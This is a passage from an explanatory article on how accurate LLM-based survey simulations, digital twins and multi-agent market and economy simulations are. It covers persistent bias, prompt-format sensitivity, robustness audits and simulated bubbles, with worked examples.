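The third row is calculated from the first two, as the square root of 8.3² − 5.7² for the simulation and of 6.4² − 3.8² for the polls. Much of the gap between the methods therefore comes from the lean that all the races shared. That lean is close to a single observation, because one national swing affected every state. In another year the polls might have the larger lean, so the test does not establish that polls will always be ahead by two points. The difference of one winner in 14 is even weaker evidence.

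This result counts against replacing polls with silicon samples. The simulation used a current model and two sets of real-world data, on a type of question that Verasight considers arguably the best case for the method. It was still less accurate than the polls, which were themselves less accurate than usual that year. Its errors were largest among young people, independents, and those who had not voted in 2024. A persona's past vote, when known, is a good clue to its next vote, but people in these groups provide a weaker clue or none.

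### Why more agents do not help

Sellers of simulations often advertise the number of agents. In a survey of real people, a larger random sample does bring the result closer to the truth, but in a silicon sample the benefit runs out quickly. Let μ be the true average in the population, m the average that the model would give if it played an unlimited number of personas, s² the variance of the answers from one agent to the next, and n the number of agents. If the agents answer independently,

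expected squared error = (m − μ)² + s² / n

The formula comes from splitting the error into the difference between the sample's average and m, and the difference between m and μ. When their sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the expected value of the sample's average is m. The first term in the formula is the squared bias, which does not depend on n, so adding agents cannot reduce it.

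For a yes-or-no question on which the agents split evenly, the variance s² is 0.25. Chance alone then produces a typical error of 2.2 percentage points with 500 agents and 0.7 points with 5,000. If the model also has a bias of 6 points, the total error falls only from 6.4 points to 6.0, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 6. Morris and colleagues saw this in practice when they went from 500 agents to 5,000 and the error of THESEUS fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

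The same arithmetic gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as a biased simulation. A random sample of n people who all answer honestly has no bias, so its expected squared error is 0.25 / n. Setting this equal to 0.06² gives an n of about 69. On that question, a silicon sample with a 6-point bias, however large, would be no more accurate than about 69 randomly chosen residents. Yet a pollster's standard formula applied to 5,000 agents would give a margin of error of plus or minus 1.4 points, because it covers only the second term, sampling error.

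Real surveys are biased too. Morris and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Weighting corrects some of this, but the Senate polls were still biased by 3.8 points in one direction. A city choosing between a survey and a simulation would therefore need to know how each method has done on similar questions.

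Repeating a simulation does not reveal its bias. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same questionnaire about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples for comparison, for a total of 11,648 observations of 123 variables. The synthetic samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human ones.

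Agreement between runs is still useful, but users cannot assume it will last over longer periods. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) reported that the same prompt gave different results over three months. A city that reran its bus simulation in the spring could get a different answer even if neither the riders nor the fare had changed.

### One person and their twin

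The most impressive early results came from simulating individuals. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer as participants in American election surveys, its choices matched the participants' actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's summary. However, party and ideology largely determine which candidate people vote for.

The Stanford twins built from two-hour interviews had a relative accuracy of 85% on a broader questionnaire, the General Social Survey. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when asked again. The adjustment is fair because a twin should not have to be more consistent than the person it simulates. Some of the Stanford group now have a commercial interest in such results through Simile.

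A relative accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing what a much cruder method would score. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides that comparison. This group of business-school academics ran 19 preregistered studies, with plans fixed in advance, and measured 164 outcomes on subjects from luxury goods to job applications. Each twin was a GPT-4.1 agent given its human counterpart's answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Many of the studies were new, so the model could not have read their results.

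Peng and colleagues scored individual accuracy by dividing the average gap between a person's answers and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 5 the range is 4, so a twin that is off by one point scores 0.75. The twins averaged 0.748. People repeating their own answers had scored 0.817 on an earlier set of questions, which makes the twins' relative accuracy about 92%. But answers picked at random scored 0.629, which is 77% of 0.817. The twins' score was a little under two-thirds of the way from the random score to the human one. The Stanford test's 85% also needs to be compared with a random score, which would be different because that test used other questions and another scoring rule.

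The 500 answers also added very little to this score. Personas with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, were not significantly less accurate than the full twins. Both could score well by staying near the middle of the scale, which limits how far off a guess can be.

For each outcome, correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had simulated twins that gave higher answers than other twins. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The average correlation was 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins carried some information about the real people. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. If answers follow a bell curve, a programme that used such twins to judge which of two residents cared more about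 a bus route would be right about 56% of the time.

Here the detailed personal data did help. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full persona, while the accuracy score barely moved, from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need about 180 participants' answers to the new question to match the twins' average correlation. The twins therefore have a real advantage when surveying 180 people isn't possible, but only a small one for a bus operator that can survey that many.

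The correlation in the Stanford test was higher, but it was measured across the questions that each person answered. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers nearly everyone gives, for example that they trust doctors more than advertisers. Correlation across people on a single question is closer to what an agency needs to tell one household from another.

The personal data did not improve estimates of the population average. The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human one, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error from a survey of about ten people. On this evidence, a city that wants only the average gains nothing by interviewing 500 riders at length and storing their answers about themselves. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one might use the same answers better, but Verasight found that newer models and added information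 about each respondent improved some of its estimates and made others worse.

### Flattened and exaggerated groups

The twins also resembled each other too much. Their answers had a lower standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, than the humans' answers in 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Bisbee and colleagues had found the same lack of variation in earlier silicon samples. In a policy simulation, the people left out are often the ones who matter most. For example, a simulation might show a population that finds losing the night bus mildly inconvenient and miss the few riders who would lose their jobs without it.

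Tests have found that simulations can either exaggerate or understate differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in Pew's test tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. THESEUS understated the differences between parties. It pulled both towards an even split, so its Republicans were not conservative enough and its Democrats were not liberal enough. Its error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population, where the two parties' errors partly cancelled out.

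The Senate simulation also understated the differences between groups, but it got their direction right. Across subgroups, its estimates correlated at 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. A campaign could have learned something about which groups leaned its way, but it would have underestimated how far they leaned.

The way a simulation collects its answers may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose 60% of night workers and 40% of office workers oppose a timetable change. If the model must pick one answer for each persona and always picks the likelier one, every simulated night worker objects and no office worker does, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the model instead gives probabilities and shifts them towards 50%, it might give 55% and 45%, and the gap shrinks to 10. Verasight's tests fit this explanation. In its first test, the model predicted an answer for each person, and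 the results exaggerated both sides of the zoning question, while THESEUS and the Senate simulation both used probabilities. The tests also used different models and questions, so this remains a guess.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading language models in December 2026 against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

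This result is severe because the overall average contains no information about how groups differ. In the fare example, 70% of low-income riders and 30% of the others object, so the average of 50% is wrong by 20 points for each group. A model that gave 95% and 5% would correctly identify which group objects more, but would be wrong by 25 points for each. An analyst could use that answer to learn which group is more opposed, but the overall average would give a better estimate of how many people in each group object.

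Simulations match some groups better than others. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues had found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. On some questions about access to services, Ratto's models missed differences that real respondents reported. An agency that used a simulation to check whether a service reaches poor residents could therefore miss a real gap.

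A simulation can also get the answers to each question roughly right but combine them wrongly. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. They examined how strongly opinions correlate, for instance whether one dimension, such as left versus right, accounts for most of the variation. Real people often hold combinations of opinions that match no party's platform. If simulated residents hold the wrong combinations, a planner may find a package of measures that a majority accepts only in the simulation, even if the simulated support for each measure is correct.

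### The effect of a change

Some of these errors can cancel in an estimate of a treatment effect. If the simulated share of riders is too high by b₀ at the old fare and by b₁ at the new one, the error in the estimated effect is b₁ − b₀. A constant bias of 20 points therefore doesn't affect the estimate. Smaller errors in opposite directions can distort it more. If the real share falls from 60% to 55% and the simulation gives 58% at both fares, its averages are off by only two and three points, but it shows no effect.

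Simulations that answer survey questions accurately may still fail to reproduce treatment effects. The participants in Peng and colleagues' studies came from an earlier project, Twin-2K-500. That project's simulated twins of its participants reached a relative accuracy of 88% on questions held back from them, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects it tested, even though the experiments were already known and the model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

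Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models reproduced many experimental effects, at least in direction. They add that the models tended to overestimate the size of the effects, as the models in HouseholdBench did.

How much it matters that a simulation exaggerates effects depends on the decision. Suppose three fare discounts would raise ridership by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation between the predicted and real effects is 1, so an operator that has already decided to offer one of the discounts could use the simulation to find the one that attracts the most riders. But if a discount pays for itself only when it raises ridership by at least 4 points, an operator relying on the simulation would wrongly expect two of the discounts to pay for themselves.

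## What happens when simulated people interact

When simulated people interact, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input, so a mistake in simulating one bus rider can spread to others the model would otherwise have simulated correctly. Mistakes can spread the same way in simulated markets, because each order moves the price that the next trader sees.

A short calculation shows how such a mistake can grow or shrink. Suppose the share of residents who ride depends partly on how many rode the month before:

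share this month = a + b × share last month

Here b is the strength of the feedback and a is the combined effect of everything else. Once the share stops changing, it equals a / (1 − b). If the language model makes a three percentage points too low every month, the final share is too low by 3 / (1 − b) points. If service cuts drive more riders away, b might be 0.5, and the error doubles to 6 points. With b = 0.8, the error is 15 points. If emptier buses attract people who dislike crowds, b might be −0.5, and the error shrinks to 2 points.

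Interaction can also correct mistakes. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated around 10,000 communities of AI agents and found that, on questions with a correct answer, discussion made majorities more accurate on average. That result may not apply to questions without a correct answer, such as whether a fare is fair.

### Matching every individual

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) proves that a simulation can match every individual's behaviour and still predict the opposite of a policy's real effect. In a version of its example, two friends want to meet at one of two bus stops. In the first round, each picks a stop at random. In the second, the first friend always keeps the same stop. If the second friend has no information, they do the same, and the two meet half the time.

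Now suppose the second friend learns which stop the first one chose. A real person goes to the same stop, so the friends always meet, while a simulated person goes to the other stop, so they never meet. In both cases, each friend still picks each stop half the time in every round, so a test of individual choices would find that the simulation matches real people perfectly. Yet sharing the information raises the chance of meeting by 50 percentage points among real people and lowers it by 50 in the simulation. No sensible model would behave quite like this, but the example shows that a simulation can get individual rates right and still get the effect of sharing information wrong.

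Zheng and colleagues tested how often real simulations fail, using eight language models and 30 classic social-science experiments. Each model first predicted the direction of an experiment's effect from a description, and then agents played by the same model acted the experiment out. The score is the share of runs with the right direction minus the share with the reverse. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it predicted and 0.453 when its agents acted. In the acted version, 66% of runs had the right direction, 21% had the reverse and the rest showed no effect.

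All eight models did worse when acting. Their average score on experiments about networks and communication was 0.011, close to what guessing would give. Results also got worse with more steps between the intervention and the outcome, which fits the idea that errors accumulate. Doubling the number of agents made no significant difference, but GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on how the role instruction was worded.

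Memory may explain part of the gap between predicting and acting. The experiments are famous, so a model trained on accounts of them can recall the results when asked directly, while an agent inside the experiment is given only its own situation. With a new policy, the model would have no results to recall, so its predictions would be worse and the gap might be smaller.

### One persona in three layouts

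*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the University of Southern California, is the best-known demonstration of how fragile these simulations can be. Its first experiment uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. But over the experiment's ten rounds, two steady cooperators earn 30 points each, while two steady defectors earn 10 each.

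The researchers gave both agents the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. They wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each condition 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

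*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study from October, reports that GPT-5.2's cooperation was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list. Researchers would therefore have reported either near-perfect or low cooperation, depending on which format they happened to use.

The texts differ slightly. The list turns "while staying competitive" into a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive", which could make an agent more aggressive. But the table contains the same command and almost the same phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated about 97% of the time. Small differences in wording therefore cannot explain the whole shift.

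Other changes mattered less. Describing the two actions in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Showing the history of the game as a story rather than a table, or adding summary statistics, changed it by at most 6 points. DeepSeek's cooperation was steadier throughout but still shifted by 7.7 points between the paragraph and the table.

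Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One copied the model's last move, one chose at random, one always cooperated and one always defected. The table shows how much changing the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation.

| Layouts compared | Against simple programs (average) | Against another GPT-5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph and list | 27 points | 75 points |
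| Paragraph and table | 59 points | 1 point |
| List and table | 32 points | 74 points |

Interaction nearly tripled the effect of the list and almost erased the effect of the table. Against the program that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible, since cooperating with this program pays 3 and defecting pays 5, so the table agents must have defected in practically every round. But when two table agents played each other, they cooperated in almost every round. Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have worried more about the table than the list, even though it was the list that changed the outcome for pairs.

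This is likely because only one of the four programs reacts to what the model does. Two agents react to each other, so an early defection can start retaliation that neither side ends, while two agents that begin by cooperating may never be prompted to stop.

### A hundred agents on a social network

In the second experiment, 100 agents spent 15 rounds on a simulated social network, discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent saw recent posts from its direct neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Each also had a short biography and a stance that never changed, so the experiment measured who interacted with whom and could not show agents changing their minds.

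In May, Ye and colleagues varied five settings with GPT-5.2 and measured the share of replies and reposts that stayed within one camp (against, neutral or in favour). Three settings mattered:

- Connecting like-minded agents somewhat more often at the start raised the share from 46% to 54%, and a further increase left it at 54%.
- Putting supporters of regulation in the best-connected positions gave 76%, compared with 69% when opponents held them.
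- Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%.

The probability that an agent was active in a round, and the number of past rounds it could see, had no significant effect.

The paper treats a share above 50% as a sign of an echo chamber, so the first setting appears to create one. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary when there are three camps. A second measure, assortativity, corrects for the mixing expected by chance, and it was already positive in the least clustered network. The agents favoured their own camp in every version, and the setting changed how strongly they did so.

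The October study repeated part of this experiment and found that different settings mattered. For GPT-5.2, the probability of being active mattered this time and the number of posts did not. The two papers used different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of a longer feed also fell, from 2.6 points to 0.6. A setting that one audit finds harmless may therefore not be harmless in the next.

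Ye and colleagues also rewrote the personas from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of cases, but they replied to or reposted people from other camps about 5 percentage points more often. Although this change would have been hard to notice by reading individual decisions, assortativity fell by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most clustered starting networks in May.

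### Robustness audits

A robustness audit checks whether a result survives reasonable changes to a simulation's design. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues present TRAILS, a taxonomy of what to change. At the agent level, it covers the language model, persona, reasoning method and memory. At the interaction level, it covers who meets whom, what they can do, and how an intervention reaches them. At the system level, it covers the network or institutions around the agents and the population's size and make-up. A separate list covers changes in presentation that should not affect the result, such as layout, the order of instructions, synonyms and the format of the agent's memory.

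How much to test depends on the claim. Suppose a city's simulation of a fare rise shows ridership falling, then the operator cutting evening buses, then ridership falling further. The city could use it in three ways:

- An exploratory claim would be that a fare rise might set off a spiral of cuts. The city should check that the spiral does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model.
- An explanatory claim would be that most riders leave because of the cuts and not because of the price. This needs tests of the agents, their memory, the interaction rules and the environment, including a run in which the operator cuts nothing.
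- A policy claim would be that a $2.50 fare lowers the share of residents who ride by no more than 4 percentage points after a year. This needs the widest audit, because officials may read the number as a reliable prediction.

Ye and colleagues propose an audit card with five steps. The modeller states the claim, chooses the changes and says which of them correspond to something real, fixes the test for success before seeing any results, reports how the outcome moved, and limits the claim accordingly. Fixing the test in advance also makes it harder to pick a configuration that suits a conclusion. For the policy claim, the results might look like this (all figures are invented):

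| Change | Level | Fall in share riding |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 points |
| A different language model | Agent | 3.4 points |
| Personas as lists, not paragraphs | Presentation | 3.2 points |
| Agents hear from ten neighbours, not five | Interaction | 3.7 points |
| Operator cuts a bus below 40 boardings, not 30 | System | 7.5 points |

The last row exceeds the 4-point limit, but it describes a real choice that the operator controls. The verdict on the card would be "scope-limited", and the city could still say that the loss stays under 4 points if the operator keeps its current rule for cutting buses. If the bullet-point lists had produced the 7.5-point fall, the verdict would be "implementation-sensitive". The city could not make the claim valid by adding a condition, because bullet points don't correspond to anything about its residents. The other two verdicts are "robust" and, for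 audits with too few tests or too much noise, "inconclusive".

An obvious objection to such an audit is the amount of computation it requires. TRAILS has 13 dimensions. Testing one alternative for each, with 30 runs per version, takes 420 runs including the original. Testing every combination takes about 246,000 runs across 8,192 versions. One run of the Chicago simulation needed about 275,000 model calls, so at that rate even the smaller audit would take over 100 million calls.

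Ye and colleagues recommend that modellers concentrate on the dimensions most closely tied to the claim. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their finding that nobody can tell which dimensions matter without testing them. Few people would have guessed, for example, that bullet points mattered more than the moral framing of the game. A first pass over many dimensions, with only a few runs each, would probably catch effects as large as that one. The modeller could then use the remaining runs to test the dimensions that changed the results.

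TRAILS also leaves out the choice of outcome measure, which can reverse a finding without any change to the simulation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies and varied the agents' personalities. In societies with more varied personalities, opinions were more widely spread but split less into separate camps. Variety therefore increased polarisation if polarisation means the spread of opinions, but reduced it if polarisation means division into camps.

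### Two simulations that tested themselves

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After each round, every agent filled in the same six-item questionnaire, which gave a score from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). They repeated the discussion with six language models and ran a control in which agents answered the questionnaire every round without discussion.

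Claude Opus 5 agents converged even in the control without discussion, so discussion does not explain their agreement. The standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47 and fell to 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without it. Discussion did make a difference among GPT-4.1 agents, where the standard deviation started at the same level but fell to 0.34 with discussion and rose to 0.60 without it.

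The researchers then gave the agents firmer personas on opposite sides. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its side. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed split into two camps, while only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents stayed on their original side. The differences between models largely persisted with a second topic, the four-day week, and with twice as many agents and rounds, so they are fairly stable, though each condition had at most five runs. A city that simulated a public debate about its fare could therefore get consensus or deadlock depending on which model it used.

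In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested how the details in a persona affect political separation between agents. They built 500 agents from respondents to a 2020 American election survey and let them share news and follow each other on a platform resembling Twitter. With full personas, Democrats and Republicans separated almost completely. The researchers then removed each agent's statement of party loyalty, past vote, and lists of people and groups it loved or hated. Ties across party lines rose towards the level in real Twitter networks, even though the agents still had an ideology and a list of political concerns.

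Everything the researchers removed was based on a real person's answers, so more information about individuals made the group less realistic. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records what people think about a topic but not how much they care. Someone who reports disliking a politician may not think about him for weeks, whereas an agent's prompt includes that dislike every time it makes a decision. No version of the personas matched all the real-world benchmarks. Those benchmarks came from politicians and their followers, who are not typical users.

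### Robust and still wrong

An audit compares a simulation with other versions of itself, so it cannot detect a bias that all the versions share. In HouseholdBench, three leading models all greatly overestimated how much of a permanent rise in income a household would spend. A modeller who swapped one of these models for another would have got a similar result and missed the error.

Interaction may strengthen a shared bias. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that, across three model families, the models' built-in leanings had the most influence on how opinions changed on a simulated network. Its tests were small, but if the finding is general, adding more models to an audit would not remove the problem.

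A German simulation shows how this could mislead a government. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) turned 514 survey respondents into agents and asked them, over 16 simulated quarters, how willing they would be to vote for a party that wants to phase out new petrol and diesel cars. Before each answer, the agents saw current support in their state and nationwide. Those figures came from the respondents' real answers in the first round and from the agents' answers after that, so any upward drift fed into the next round.

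The researchers ran the simulation with prompts in German and English, and with summaries in an environmental and a neutral style. Support rose in all four versions, and the prompt mainly affected how tightly opinions clustered at the top of the scale. The claim that support rises would therefore pass this test by the audit card's standard. But all four versions used GPT-4o mini, which may simply lean towards climate policy, and the researchers did not compare the trend with later German opinion. Running the agents without the support figures would show whether the drift depends on social influence. Someone would have to survey the 514 respondents again to find out whether real Germans moved the same way.

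## Simulated markets and economies

The agents in the German simulation stood for human voters, so the only way to test their accuracy is to compare them with human voters. Comparison with humans doesn't suit every simulated market, because language models now set some real prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

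Suppose a stock exchange wants to know whether pausing trading after a sharp fall would stop a panic. If its simulated agents stand for human investors, they must panic when people would. An agent that calmly works out what a share is worth makes the simulation invalid, even if its trades are sensible. But if the exchange wants to know how LLM traders would react to a pause, the agents are examples of what it is studying, so they don't need to resemble people. Their setting must be realistic, including the model, its instructions, the information it gets and the rivals it faces.

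Pricing agents already exist, so simulations can copy them. Trading agents are rarer, and professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). For now, simulations of LLM traders mostly describe a market that may exist in the future.

### From forecasts to a price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory experiment in which six people advised imaginary pension funds, with language models in the six places. In each of 50 periods, the program shows every agent the past prices, its own forecasts and its earnings. Each agent then forecasts the next period's price. Higher forecasts make the funds want more of the asset, so the program sets the current price with a clearing rule, which balances demand and supply:

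price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The program pays each agent according to how close its earlier forecast was to the new price, adds that price to the record and starts the next period.

The asset's fundamental value, the worth of its future dividends, is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price is 60 if all six agents forecast 60, and about 98 if they all forecast 100. Subtracting 60 from both sides of the rule gives price − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05, so about 95% of any shared forecast error carries over into the price.

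In other simulations, agents trade by placing orders. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the program picks one agent at a time to place a limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. An order book matches buyers with sellers. Some simulations also put news or other investors' posts in the prompt.

### Bubbles among people and models

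Saxena and colleagues ran their market with fifteen models, one at a time, and found that each had its own way of forecasting. Five models produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. With three others, the price stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, came closest to the human results.

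| | People | Qwen3-14B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a bubble | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Average peak price | 790 | 919 | 60 |
| Periods from start of bubble to peak | 15.6 | 6.6 | none |
| Periods from peak to half the peak | 3.2 | 8.6 | none |

Qwen3-14B's bubbles were roughly as large as those in human markets, where prices climbed slowly and collapsed quickly, but its prices rose faster and took longer to fall. An exchange that wants to test a trading pause needs a realistic collapse, which the model reproduces poorly. The human figures come from only six markets.

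Agents caused bubbles only if they were capable enough to extrapolate a trend, and Qwen3-14B caused none when the researchers switched off its reasoning. But several of the more capable models forecast the fundamental value instead, so upgrading to a more capable model can make a simulation of people less accurate. OpenAI's o3 did form bubbles, but it also recognised the original experiment, so it may have behaved like people because it had memorised the results.

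Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found much calmer markets with models from 2024. They had 20 copies of one model trade a share worth 14 units over 30 periods, and ran 19 markets with people for comparison. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units away from the share's value. The gap was about 0.7 units in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet market and about 5 units in the GPT-3.5 market, which had the largest gap among the six models. Most of the models also used less varied strategies than people, and Henning and colleagues advise against using LLM markets to mimic human ones.

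The two studies used different models and different market rules, so they do not show that newer models trade more erratically. In Saxena and colleagues' market, a forecast that everyone shares largely comes true because they share it. Henning and colleagues bought back every share for 14 at the end, which gave traders a reason to return to that value. Still, an exchange that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents to test its trading pause would have seen no panic for the pause to stop.

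### Several models in one market

Saxena and colleagues also put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. About half the runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models form bubbles when they trade with copies of themselves. In some runs the bubble began after 25 calm periods. The price rose well above 650, which it could not have done unless the models that normally forecast 60 had changed their behaviour.

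In one experiment, a Gemini-3-Flash agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents in a simulated market. It first forecast 60, then began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points per period out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen agents averaged 388. Bubbles formed and burst faster than in an all-Qwen market. GPT-5 Mini earned only 320 points in the same position, and bubbles were slower than in the all-Qwen market.

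Saxena and colleagues' description of Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the other agents is a little strong, because agents earn points for accurate forecasts and don't take points from each other. The Qwen agents earned only about 4% less alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training data that described the experiment, and real markets have no published formula it could recall.

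### Half a billion households

A simulated household economy repeats a similar loop, usually once per simulated month. In EconAgent, as *Shachi* (2025) describes it, language-model agents decide how much to work and consume, while the program collects taxes and adjusts the interest rate by fixed rules. If the tax on a $3,000 wage rises from 20% to 25%, an agent's take-home pay falls from $2,400 to $2,250. The agent may spend less, work more or draw on savings. The program adds up all the agents' choices and uses the totals to update the economy for the next month. A rise in the interest rate affects agents by increasing what their savings earn.

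In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 500 million synthetic household personas and used 12 million of them in their main experiment. Each household could postpone a purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it. The purchase price and the credit limit were both 20,000 yuan in one version and 30,000 in the other. A small model trained on 2.9 million survey-based examples made the choices, and a separate ledger calculated each household's cash, debt and repayments over a year. In the 30,000-yuan version, average spending was 2,887 yuan higher and the share of households that defaulted was 1.7 percentage points higher.

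The same model learned a little about individual households. It correctly answered 74.55% of household finance questions it had not seen in training, while always choosing the most common answer to each question scores 71.77%. The model's lead rose from less than three points to about six on a measure that gives rare answers equal weight.

Even a much higher score would be weak evidence that a simulation can predict a policy's effect, because a simulation can be nearly right at both settings and still miss the change between them, as in the bus example. A model in which every household always postpones could be right about 70% of households at the lower limit and 65% at the higher one, yet predict no effect from changing the limit.

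If a model gets a share q of yes-or-no choices right, its estimate of the share who buy can be wrong by up to 1 − q, because all its mistakes might be in the same direction. With 74.55% accuracy, the error could be up to about 25 percentage points at each credit limit and about 51 for the difference between them. Mistakes usually partly cancel, but the accuracy score doesn't show how much.

Leading models also predict the most common outcome too often. In one HouseholdBench task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but Huang and colleagues found that three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. Unemployment lasts two months on average if half of unemployed workers leave it each month, but nearly 17 months if only 6% do. A government that relied on a simulation with the lower rate would greatly overestimate the cost of unemployment benefits.

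Li and colleagues also simulated a real policy, China's 2018 income-tax cut, for 1,060 households. YN-master-9B, the model with the smallest errors in individual households' yearly spending, still underestimated average spending by 19.7%. The tax cut was worth about 221 yuan per household over the simulated months. YN-master-9B's households responded by spending 904 yuan less, while those of a smaller model, YN-Lite-4B, spent 503 yuan more. A finance ministry using the two models would get opposite predictions of the tax cut's effect on spending, with the less plausible prediction coming from the model with smaller household-level errors.

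The results also depended on the language of the prompt. In a smaller version of the purchase experiment, based on 207 household records, raising the price and the credit limit by half increased spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones.

The 12 million households never affect one another. If millions of real families each spent 2,887 yuan more, shops might raise prices or hire staff, and banks might respond to the extra defaults by lending less. The experiment leaves out these responses, so its result adds up separate household responses and does not estimate the effect on the whole economy.

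### The same pattern from different behaviour

Many modellers check whether a simulated market reproduces familiar patterns in real ones, such as very large price moves being more common than a bell curve would predict ("fat tails") and turbulent days tending to follow one another. The checklist in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) requires volatility to fade slowly, with typically 95% to 99% of a disturbance remaining the next day. At 97%, half of it remains after about 23 days. *SimCity* (2025) presents a simulated economy in which language models play households, firms, the central bank and the government. The simulation matches a similar list of economic patterns, but *SimCity* states that it has not been calibrated to real data and doesn't predict reality.

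Matching these patterns is weak evidence that the agents behave like people. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that very different models can all match them, including models of rational traders, of traders who switch strategies, and of "zero-intelligence" traders who bid at random.

Sometimes the pattern depends on a setting outside the agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fitted a simple trading rule to language models' decisions and put it in a small market. When price impact (how much orders move the price) was moderate, large price moves were about as rare as a bell curve predicts, but the same traders produced fat tails when it was stronger. A modeller could therefore pass the test by adjusting the price impact, without making the traders more realistic.

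Two simulations that match the same pattern can disagree about a new policy. Let v be the size of a typical daily price move, in percent, and suppose that two simulated markets both follow

v tomorrow = 0.1 + 0.9 × v today

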